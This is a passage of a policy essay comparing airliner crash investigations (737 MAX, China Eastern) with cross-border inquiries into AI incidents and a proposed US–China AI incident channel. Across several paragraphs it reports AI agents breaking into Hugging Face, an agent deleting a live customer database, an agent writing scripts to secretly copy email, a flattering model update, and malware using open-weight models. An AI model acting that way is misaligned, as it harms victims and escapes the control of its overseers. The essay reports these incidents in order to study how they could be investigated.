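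Evidence also suggests that safeguards and surroundings matter a great deal. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. Typically, an agent doing its assigned task encountered an ordinary hazard, such as a live database it could reach. In the simulations, differences between the incidents accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models for only 2 per cent. When a simulated user had to confirm certain actions, the models caused no harm in 135 runs, but one model finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 with no safeguard.

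Other developers could not tell from such findings whether their own models had the same tendency, but they could find out by running the rebuilt incident on those models, even if nobody understood the tendency. Wang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, this way. It did not cause harm in five simulations where at least four of the earlier models had.

It therefore seems possible to overcome the lack of a mature failure science, at least when the causes lie in an agent's instructions, tools or surroundings, or in how a company manages its tests. Investigators would need the full context of the harmful step and the right to restart the model from that point with one thing changed. They could do this on the developer's premises, much as accredited representatives attend component tests.

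Causes that lie in a model's training are harder to establish. Investigators would need the developer's training records, and might need the developer to train another version of the model. A government with a leading AI company is unlikely to promise foreign investigators this cooperation in advance. In such cases a joint inquiry would often have to settle for a probable cause, which is also what the NTSB determined for the Tempe crash.

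## Few manufacturers and identical products in the 737 MAX crashes and in AI

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed less than five months apart, Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. Investigators found that the same flight-control function had pushed the nose down in both. Boeing had built both aircraft to the same design, so a finding about that design applied to every 737 MAX.

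A joint investigation is worthwhile for countries that had no part in the crash in large part because a few manufacturers supply identical aircraft to many countries. AI seems to lack this advantage, because anyone can build on a model or release a new one. The 737 MAX cases show how concentration in aircraft manufacturing helps and hinders investigators, and they make it easier to judge how much AI differs.

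### How Indonesia worked with the United States and Boeing

Lion Air 610 was a domestic flight from Jakarta that fell into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. Indonesia was the State of Occurrence, the State of Registry and the State of the Operator, so its transport safety committee, the KNKT, led the inquiry. The United States took part as the country of design and manufacture. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) also lists accredited representatives from Australia and Singapore, which assisted, and from Malaysia, which supplied information. The Australian representative helped read the flight recorders, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

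In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, described the American role in the investigation to the US Senate. His investigators had access to all the data. They helped to read the recorders, take apart a sensor, run simulations and interview airline and maintenance staff, and they reviewed the draft report. Advisers from Boeing, the engine maker General Electric and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), went with them to the crash site.

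The function at fault was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

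The day before the crash, engineers had replaced the left sensor with a repaired one that read about 21 degrees too high. Their installation test did not reveal the error. That evening, the aircraft repeatedly trimmed nose-down while another crew flew it to Jakarta, until they switched off the electric trim. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots lost control.

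The KNKT traced the sensor by its serial number to an American repair company, Xtra Aerospace, which had worked on it in November 2017. It concluded that Xtra had most likely calibrated the sensor wrongly, and that the position of one switch on the test equipment could explain the error. A badly calibrated sensor should not bring down an airliner, so the KNKT needed Boeing's safety analyses to find out why this one had.

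Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", so it did not have to do the more detailed analysis that could have exposed the reliance on a single sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing's simulator tests for the classification had never let MCAS move the stabiliser to its full limit of 2.5 degrees, and neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained its reasoning to the investigation team in a 2019 presentation, and the team could not have learned it from the wreckage.

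### The second crash and the grounding

In November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how pilots should respond to such a failure, and the FAA made the procedure compulsory with an emergency directive. The aircraft stayed in service while Boeing began to change the software. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed 132 days after Lion Air 610.

Shortly after take-off, the left sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French accident bureau BEA, gives the likely reason. The sensor's manufacturer had concluded from wind tunnel tests and modelling that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The manufacturer had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If it is right, the two sensors failed for unrelated reasons. Comparing the two flights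 then mattered because it made the design hard to overlook, while investigators who looked only at their own country's crash could have stopped at a repair error or a bird strike.

Ethiopia needed help reading the flight recorders, which were damaged. Germany declined because the software was new, and France agreed to do it, according to Africanews' *Ethiopian crash France accepts black box analysis US grounds Boeing* (2019). AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* says Ethiopia chose Paris to keep the analysis independent of the American manufacturer. Ethiopian, French and American investigators checked the extracted data together. Eight days after the Ethiopian crash, BEA's *Safety Investigation into Boeing 737 MAX 8 Accident* (2019) reported "clear similarities" between the two flights.

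| Date | What happened | Days since the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 crashes | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues its emergency directive | 9 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes | 132 |
| 13 March 2019 | The United States grounds the 737 MAX, after China, the EU and others | 135 |
| 18 March 2019 | The BEA announces the similarities | 140 |
| 19 September 2019 | The NTSB issues seven recommendations | 325 |
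| 25 October 2019 | Indonesia publishes its final report | 361 |
| 18 November 2020 | The United States lets the aircraft fly again | 751 |
| 23 December 2022 | Ethiopia publishes its final report | 1,516 |

National regulators separately grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had compared the flight recorders from the two crashes, because they suspected that both new aircraft had crashed in the same way. The investigators' work mattered more afterwards, because it identified a specific defect that Boeing had to correct before regulators lifted the ban.

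### How one correction reached every aircraft

Boeing said in a statement on the Indonesian report that MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, activates once instead of repeatedly, and can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training. Airlines worldwide had almost 400 of the aircraft by March 2019, and all of them needed the same change. No airline had to devise its own fix, and regulators could keep any unmodified aircraft grounded.

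One of the investigators' findings also applied to other aircraft. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise a failure and react immediately, but in both crashes several alarms went off together and the pilots did not react as expected. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make every American airliner manufacturer re-examine safety assessments that rested on this assumption. It also asked the FAA to alert other regulators that approve airliner designs, naming those of the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Russia. Indonesia's final report repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 of its own.

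### What it cost to depend on one manufacturer

Indonesia had examined the 737 MAX before approving it. In April 2017 its officials spent ten days with Boeing near Seattle, at the same time as officials from Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Boeing discussed MCAS in its briefing. Indonesia's review produced nine additional requirements, on matters such as bilingual signs and landing on water, none of them about MCAS. All four countries relied on Boeing's account of its design and on the FAA's approval of it. The KNKT found that Boeing had not submitted required documents and that the FAA's flight-control specialists might not have known how the design had changed. When there is one manufacturer and one main regulator, a mistake that both miss can get past every other country's checks.

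Having few manufacturers didn't make the first correction quick or reliable either. Boeing controlled the software and was still working on the fix when the second aircraft crashed. Until the fix was ready, pilots had only the written procedure. Ethiopian Airlines had distributed the information about MCAS through an electronic document system, and the BEA believed this gave the airline no way of knowing whether crews had read and understood it.

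The Ethiopian inquiry also ended in an open dispute. Its final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gave "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS as the one probable cause. The head of the inquiry blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022).

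The BEA agreed about MCAS but thought the report covered the crew's actions inadequately. It argued that before MCAS first activated, the pilots had not followed the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed, and the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot. Later they did not reduce thrust when the aircraft was flying too fast, and the excess speed made the controls harder to move. The first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience, and the BEA complained that the published transcript left out passages showing his difficulties.

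According to BEA (2023), the BEA and the NTSB commented on a January 2021 draft of the report. When the changes did not satisfy them, they asked Ethiopia to append their comments, as was their right under Annex 13. Ethiopia published the report without the NTSB's comments and with a link to a document that was not the version the BEA had asked it to use. The NTSB then published its comments itself (NTSB, 2022), and the BEA did the same a week later. Flightradar24 calls this a highly unusual step.

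Every party had something at stake. Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state, and the NTSB comes from the country that designed and approved the aircraft. The BEA's criticism carries more weight because France, home of Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, had no evident reason to deflect blame from Boeing. The dispute was about how much the crew had contributed, but all three bureaus accepted the role of MCAS, and Boeing's correction was in service two years before the Ethiopian report appeared. A joint investigation can therefore produce its most useful result while the participants still disagree about much else.

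### How many companies lead in AI

Two companies, Airbus and Boeing, build nearly all the world's large airliners. The most capable AI models also come from a few companies. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, have made nearly every model that outside testers ranked first for general ability. Including developers somewhat further behind, there are roughly a dozen, almost all in the United States or China. The others include Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Mistral, in France, is the best-known exception.

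The claim that AI has too many makers is therefore largely wrong about the frontier, though it does hold for the many thousands of companies that build products on other people's models. These companies resemble airlines more than aircraft manufacturers, since they decide how to use a product they did not design. Airlines differ a good deal in training and maintenance, and this affects safety. The Lion Air aircraft landed safely with the same faulty sensor the evening before it crashed, because another crew was flying it and responded differently. Likewise, a model may delete a customer's database at one company and do no harm at another that never gave it access to live records.

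Hosted models run on computers that the developer controls, which makes them easier to correct than aircraft in one respect. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and no user had to install anything. But a developer can make such a correction without telling anyone what was wrong. Its own customers are then safe, while a competitor whose model has the same weakness learns nothing. The NTSB's recommendation about other manufacturers' aircraft addressed this problem, and a joint AI investigation would need to issue similar recommendations.

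Since most leading hosted models are American, the United States would take part in nearly every inquiry involving them, as it did in the Indonesian and Ethiopian crash inquiries. Other governments would again depend heavily on the United States and its companies. But they have accepted that dependence for aircraft, and Ethiopia showed that a country can limit it by having some of the analysis done outside the United States.

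### A year's inquiry and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found in 2026 that the median leading model held the overall lead for about seven weeks. Indonesia's final report took just under a year. If each leader lasted seven weeks, the lead would change about seven times in that period, and 28 times in the 198 weeks that Ethiopia needed for its report.

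These figures overstate the problem. A model that loses the lead usually stays in service, because customers have built products around it and newer models may cost more. A better comparison would be the time until the developer retires the model, which varies and is often much longer than seven weeks. An inquiry also produces results before its final report. The BEA reported the similarities in eight days. METR and Redwood's investigators finished their last visit to OpenAI 34 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, which is less than the median time a model holds the lead, though their evidence had serious gaps.

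Speed alone would not settle whether a finding about one model still holds for the next. The 737 MAX, for example, was derived from an older 737, and Boeing considered the two similar enough that pilots needed no additional training on conditions such as an MCAS failure. The aircraft were similar in most respects, but they differed in MCAS. Likewise, a shared name is not enough to establish whether a new AI model has kept or lost its predecessor's faults.

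What happens to a finding depends mainly on what it is about:

| Subject of the finding | Example | When it still holds for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | xAI's change that made Grok bring up "white genocide" | If the developer kept the same instructions, which anyone with access can check |
| Tools and surroundings | The Replit agent that could reach a live database | If the customer gives the new model the same access |
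| Training | The flattering GPT-4o update | Possibly, if the developer used similar data or rewards again; only tests or training records can show it |
| The developer's practices | OpenAI's handling of alerts in June and early July | Until the company changes the practice, whatever model it is running |

Findings about practices last longest. At Boeing, the assumption about pilots' reactions mattered well beyond one aircraft. Findings about training are the least certain, but developers can check them with fairly little effort by running the rebuilt incident on the new model, as Wang and colleagues did. Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model causes the harm in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of *n* runs without harm would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59. So 59 harmless runs in a row would be good evidence that the fault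 had gone, at least in that situation. A model might recognise a well-known test, so investigators would have to vary the details.

For hosted models, this gap looks possible to close. Governments could require a developer to keep the version involved in a serious incident until the inquiry ends, and to test each successor on a reconstruction of the incident before releasing it. Investigators could send preliminary findings to the other leading developers within thirty days, the deadline that Annex 13 already sets for preliminary reports. With only about a dozen developers, the findings would be easy to distribute. This would be a small step for governments that already make manufacturers act on emergency directives, and leading developers already test their models before release.

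### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models remove most of these advantages. Epoch AI's Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best of them were about four months behind the most capable models. If a newly released leading model caused an incident and the final report took a year, open-weight models of similar ability would have been available to download for about eight months when the report came out.

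A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't make users adopt it or effectively withdraw the old one. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its page on Hugging Face, and other users soon uploaded a copy. Users can also retrain such a model, remove its safeguards or merge it with another, and nobody has to record the change. The KNKT could trace a sensor by its serial number to one workshop and suspect a particular switch, but investigators would have no serial number or repair history for an altered model that an unknown user runs at home.

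An incident in Ukraine shows who could investigate. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that emails sent to government bodies contained malicious software known as LAMEHUG. The software sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the model turned them into commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the emails, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

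Ukraine could examine the software and read the instructions inside it, so it would have led any joint inquiry. But the model was running on a service reached through Hugging Face, an American company, so Hugging Face or its partners would have held any records of the requests. Alibaba had made the model but probably had no record of this use, and it had little to explain because the model did roughly what its user wanted. The people who could have explained the attack had no reason to cooperate. The United States might have been able to contribute more than China, although the model was Chinese.

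That was a relatively easy case, because the attackers used an outside service. A month later the security company ESET reported PromptLock, a ransomware program that used an open-weight model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, running on a machine the operator chose. ESET suspected it was only a trial version but did not know who had written it. Researchers at New York University then said it was their prototype. OpenAI would have had no logs of the model's use, and if the researchers had kept quiet, investigators might never have traced the program to them.

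Governments could help with open-weight models by making companies that run them for customers keep logs, which would have helped Ukraine, and by making developers test models before publication, when a correction can still reach every copy. Neither rule would cover someone who runs an altered model on their own computer. Banning the publication of powerful models would eventually deal with that, but it wouldn't affect copies people already have, and governments are unlikely to agree to it. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish more.

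The gap therefore appears insurmountable for privately run open-weight models, because investigators cannot count on finding out who ran or altered a model, and nobody can make a correction reach every copy. That inability to correct every copy also limits what investigators can safely publish. A detailed account of how to make a model do harm could serve as instructions for anyone who still has a copy, whereas reading about MCAS did not give anyone the power to crash an aircraft.

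However, a model with published weights is easier to study than a hosted one. Investigators in any country can download it, run it thousands of times and examine its internals without asking the developer or its government. METR and Redwood never had that access at OpenAI. If an incident comes from a fault in the published version, several countries could test it separately and compare results. In the Ethiopian inquiry, by contrast, investigators used Boeing's engineering simulator to confirm which warnings had appeared on the pilots' displays.

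## Shared interest in safety in the China Eastern crash and the US–China AI channel

China Eastern Airlines Flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, crashed in the hills of southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The crash site, the airline and the registration were Chinese, but an American company had designed and built the aircraft, which gave the United States a right to take part in the inquiry. The two governments investigated the crash together even though they were on poor terms and competed in nearly every advanced technology.

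Almost all the leading AI models come from the same two countries. In September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel resembles a small part of Annex 13. Whether it could grow into joint investigation depends on how many of the two countries' reasons for cooperating on crashes also apply to AI.

### Why rivals investigate crashes together

Chinese airlines fly hundreds of Boeing aircraft, and in May 2026 China committed to buying 200 more, according to NewKerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026). China's C919 airliner uses engines from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. A defect in any of these aircraft or engines could kill people in either country, and each country's citizens also travel on the other's airlines.

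After a Boeing aircraft crashes in China, each side needs something the other has. The Chinese authorities hold the wreckage and the recorders, while Boeing's engineers know how the aircraft should have behaved. Boeing and its regulator need that evidence to learn whether thousands of other aircraft have the same fault. The two governments can exchange evidence and expertise without trusting each other much, especially as the next crash may reverse their roles.

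Crash findings also seldom give away an advantage. Boeing sells its aircraft to Chinese airlines, whose mechanics take them apart for maintenance, so an investigator learns little about the product that a customer could not. Aviation does have valuable secrets that governments try to steal. In November 2022, eight months after the China Eastern crash, an American court sentenced a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal engine technology from GE's aviation business. CFM, which GE co-owns, had made the engines of the crashed aircraft, and its specialists were advising the American investigators. The espionage case could be kept separate from the crash investigation because Xu wanted to learn how GE makes its fan blades, and investigators don't need to know that to find out whether a blade broke.

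### American investigators in a Chinese inquiry

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the China Eastern inquiry. The NTSB appointed an accredited representative, with advisers from Boeing, CFM and the FAA. A team travelled to China in early April 2022, under an arrangement that let it start work without the usual pandemic quarantine.

Searchers had found the cockpit voice recorder two days after the crash and the flight data recorder four days later, both badly damaged. In April the NTSB said it was helping the CAAC to download the voice recorder at its laboratory in Washington. China let its main rival's specialists work on one of the two most important pieces of evidence, presumably because it wanted the data and they had the experience to recover it.

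The Chinese authorities have published much less than they shared. On 20 April 2022 the CAAC released a summary of its preliminary report, which covered the crew's qualifications, the aircraft's maintenance, the weather and the cargo, and gave no cause. On the first two anniversaries of the crash, it issued short statements saying the work was continuing. In 2025, news outlets reported that it had refused a request for information about the inquiry because disclosure could endanger national security and social stability. China had still not published a final report in November 2026, according to *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times. By then four years and eight months had passed since the crash, almost a year longer than Ethiopia took to produce its disputed report on the 737 MAX.

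In the same article, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, says that when countries do not produce reports, it is most often because the investigating body lacks enough qualified staff. In some cases, he says, the subject is sensitive because investigators suspect that someone crashed the aircraft on purpose. Shahidi was speaking about countries in general, and China has given no detailed public explanation. A staff shortage seems unlikely in a country with such a large aviation authority. The CAAC was also in an awkward position, because it both regulates Chinese airlines and investigates their accidents, and China Eastern is state-owned.

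Cooperation had drawbacks for China too. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported what the flight data suggested, citing people familiar with American officials' preliminary assessment. Annex 13 forbids participants in an investigation from leaking such information, and whoever the newspaper's sources were, a leak like this gives a government reason to share less next time.

A shared interest in safety was enough to bring the United States into the China Eastern inquiry, but it has not produced a public account for all the other countries whose airlines fly the 737-800. American investigators' access to evidence did not depend on China publishing a report. If they had seen signs of a defect in the 737-800, the NTSB could have made urgent recommendations to the FAA, much as it issued seven on the 737 MAX before Indonesia finished its report.

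### How often aviation falls short, and the new rules

The publication rate for final reports was 57 per cent in IATA's figures for 2018 to 2023. In November 2026, Mark Searle, IATA's global director of safety, said the rate was "floating around that 50%" and had not really improved.

In two recent cases described in the Reuters article, an inquiry was under way but it was unclear when or whether a report would appear. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. Observers expected a draft final report around October 2026, but in mid-November it was still unclear when the final version would appear. Saudi Arabia opened an Annex 13 investigation after a stabbing in the cockpit of a flydubai aircraft bound for Israel on 30 September 2026. Nobody outside the Saudi government seemed to know whether it would publish a preliminary report, and the government did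 not answer Reuters' questions.

Amendment 20 to Annex 13, which ICAO adopted in March 2026, deals with part of this problem. ICAO's announcement, reposted in ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026), adds some detail to the European Commission's account of the draft. Investigators must have access to evidence "without delay" as well as without restriction. The advice on conflicts of interest covers both real and perceived conflicts. A government with such a conflict may invite other countries, not just ICAO, to observe its investigation. It may also release verified facts promptly, and it should keep victims' families informed.

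Even after the amendment begins to apply in November 2028, a government investigating a crash by its own state-owned airline could decline to bring in observers and never finish its report, without penalty. Roughly half of aviation's investigation reports never appear, yet countries still find the system worth keeping, even though a joint AI regime with the same record would look like a failure.

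### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI. The United States had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS, a Washington research institute, published its analysis *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed something more specific, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The talks left out American restrictions on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

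Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the idea in Washington a few days later. Their governments published separate accounts, quoted in Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
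| Purpose of the talks | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The statements match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese version kept the ordinary term. The difference may be stylistic, but most people would take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems, so the two governments could later disagree about whether the agreement covers an incident with a less advanced model.

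The channel did not exist when the leaders announced it. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described a system that the United States intended to propose. Bessent gave the fullest American account so far on 10 November, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the agreement had listed neither topic.

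Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations. The White House had not yet published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. The remarks reported from Shenzhen supported the September agreement but added no details about how the channel would work.

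### Warning, explaining and investigating

After an air crash, governments do at least three things for each other: they report the crash, share what they know about it, and let foreign investigators examine the evidence. Annex 13 has rules for each, but the United States and China have publicly agreed on only one of the three for AI.

| | Under Annex 13 | Between the US and China on AI, November 2026 |
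|---|---|---|
| Warning | The country where the accident happened notifies the others with a minimum of delay | Agreed in principle |
| Explaining | Participating countries must provide the relevant information they have | No public commitment |
| Investigating | Accredited representatives see the evidence and comment on the draft report | No public commitment or proposal |

Even for warnings, neither government has said what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the summit, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. For aircraft, ICAO's definitions and notification rules settle such questions in advance.

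It also matters who answers a call on the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary by Lee and Hedlin published in Spanish, describes institutions on both sides that are poorly suited to the job. The White House has set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which is working on ways for companies to report incidents but is not a regulator. China has stronger powers over its companies, but it divides those powers among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and others. Many of its best technical specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs.

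Lee and Hedlin's main point is that the governments lack the information they would need to send. A channel between governments can pass on safety incidents only as quickly as developers report them, and no federal law specifically requires American developers to do so. The accord that six American companies signed in September sets no reporting deadline. Trump's task force discussed reporting standards in November, but the administration had announced no mandatory rule when IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* was published.

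The attack on Hugging Face shows roughly how long a warning might take. The agents stopped on 13 July, and OpenAI connected them with the intrusion on 20 July. If they had broken into a Chinese company on the same dates, the warning would have arrived a week after the attack ended, even if OpenAI had told Washington at once and Washington had told Beijing within the hour. The victim would probably have noticed first, as Hugging Face did. Bessent's description, as summarised by EconoTimes, covers a government notifying the other about incidents involving its own models. It does not mention a government that finds an unidentified intruder in its systems and wants to ask whose it is.

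### Why a warning may not be enough

The political danger lies in that week. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, calls the hotline "a step in the right direction". But he argues that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The two countries have no common criteria for when to notify each other and no shared understanding of how to respond. American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue gave a similar warning in September. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their concern that a government could have only minutes to judge an incident involving nuclear command or military networks.

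LaRoche's problem arises because a guilty government would send the same message as an innocent one. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an American attack or an agent out of control. Washington would deny an attack in either case, so its denial should not change their estimate. Now suppose Washington also sends some of the stolen passwords and server addresses from the developer's logs, and these match China's records. If a real accident would produce such a match in 80 per cent of cases and a disguised attack in 10 per cent, the odds of an accident rise to eight to one, a probability of about 89 per cent. These figures are invented, and a government could prepare false logs in advance, but evidence that the recipient can check is still more useful than even a prompt assurance.

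OpenAI and Hugging Face made almost exactly this exchange in July, when they matched stolen credentials and a server name. They could establish who was responsible without discussing how the model worked. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests that the two governments could start by sharing limited technical information that does not expose sensitive details, but warns that distrust could delay even that.

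Rival states have accepted a duty to explain their actions to each other before. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow carried messages in a crisis, and Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which people often cite as a model for the AI channel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that Washington and Moscow extended the centers' work to cyber crises in 2013. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a closer precedent because it obliged the American and Soviet navies to exchange information about collisions and other incidents between their ships and aircraft. Each side explained what had happened without letting the other's officers search its ships. None of these arrangements provided for a joint inquiry.

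### The case that the two countries have too little in common

Some people would say that AI is too valuable for the aviation model to work between these two countries. An airliner's flaws are of little use to a competitor, but an AI investigation often needs material that a competitor wants. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case recorded how hundreds of agents broke into well-defended systems. A foreign government could use them to learn what the model could do, how OpenAI had set it up, and which weaknesses other companies might not have fixed. A developer can also train its own model on another model's written output, although the transcripts from one incident would be a small sample. If it obtained the weights, it would have the model itself. Sharing this material is even more sensitive because the same models have military uses.

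In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After the May summit, Trump said he had raised cybersecurity with Xi and that Xi had brought up American attacks. If each government expects the other to spy, it may treat a request for evidence as another attempt at spying.

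Commercial rivalry also keeps interfering. On 16 November the United States announced new controls on advanced chips, which took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had created. If Beijing linked the chip dispute to the AI channel, it could suspend the channel to put pressure on Washington. China did something similar in August 2022, when it cancelled or suspended several kinds of talks, including military ones, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

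Sharing AI safety findings can also help a rival compete, a problem that aviation hardly has. If American investigators discovered how to stop agents from ignoring their instructions, sharing the finding would make Chinese agents safer for everyone, but it would also make them more reliable, and so more useful and competitive. A government mainly concerned with keeping its lead might withhold the finding.

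### The case for a shared interest

The opposite view is based on what agents have already done. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that developers are losing control of agents now, and that the same could easily happen in financial markets. In September a UN scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a practical threshold, the point at which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. An agent that looks for answers wherever it can find them won't necessarily stop at a border, and what it does may surprise its developer's government as much as the victim's.

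The two countries' AI systems also depend on each other more than talk of a race suggests. Chinese companies publish their open-weight models on Hugging Face, so an attack on the platform by American agents put Chinese products at risk too. Hugging Face analysed its logs with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Engineers in both countries rely on some of the same models and services, though this is a weaker connection than flying the same aircraft.

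Developers can also share some findings without revealing much sensitive information. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training the model to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. Any developer that trains its agents against such attacks could use this warning, and OpenAI published it without revealing its training data or weights.

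Chinese officials and academics say they see a common interest with the United States. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were similar. Such statements are easy to make, and both governments wanted their summits to look successful. The American position has been less steady. In mid-September Trump called fears about AI "a hoax", according to IBTimes UK, but within two weeks he had agreed to the channel. Interest in preventing a loss of control over AI depends on leaders believing that it can happen, whereas nobody in government doubts that aircraft crash.

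### How far a remedy could go

The two positions mostly concern different kinds of evidence. Secrecy is a strong reason to refuse a rival the weights, the training records or thousands of full transcripts, but a much weaker reason to refuse a short account of which safeguard had failed, or the times, addresses and credentials that would show whether an agent was responsible for an intrusion. Investigators of the China Eastern crash could have access to the recordings because these revealed little about how to build an aircraft. For AI, governments would have to deliberately separate the useful evidence from the secret evidence.

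A modest rule could do this. A country that found an unknown agent in its systems could send the other a list of identifying details, and the other would have to ask its developers to search their logs and reply within a fixed time. A confirmed match would require a written explanation with evidence the victim could check. The rule would have to apply to both countries, and each government would first need the power to make its developers search. In the imagined attack on a Chinese company, the rule could have led OpenAI to its own agents before the 19 July alert. Chinese investigators would have learned whose agents they were and how they got out, though probably not why the model behaved as it did.

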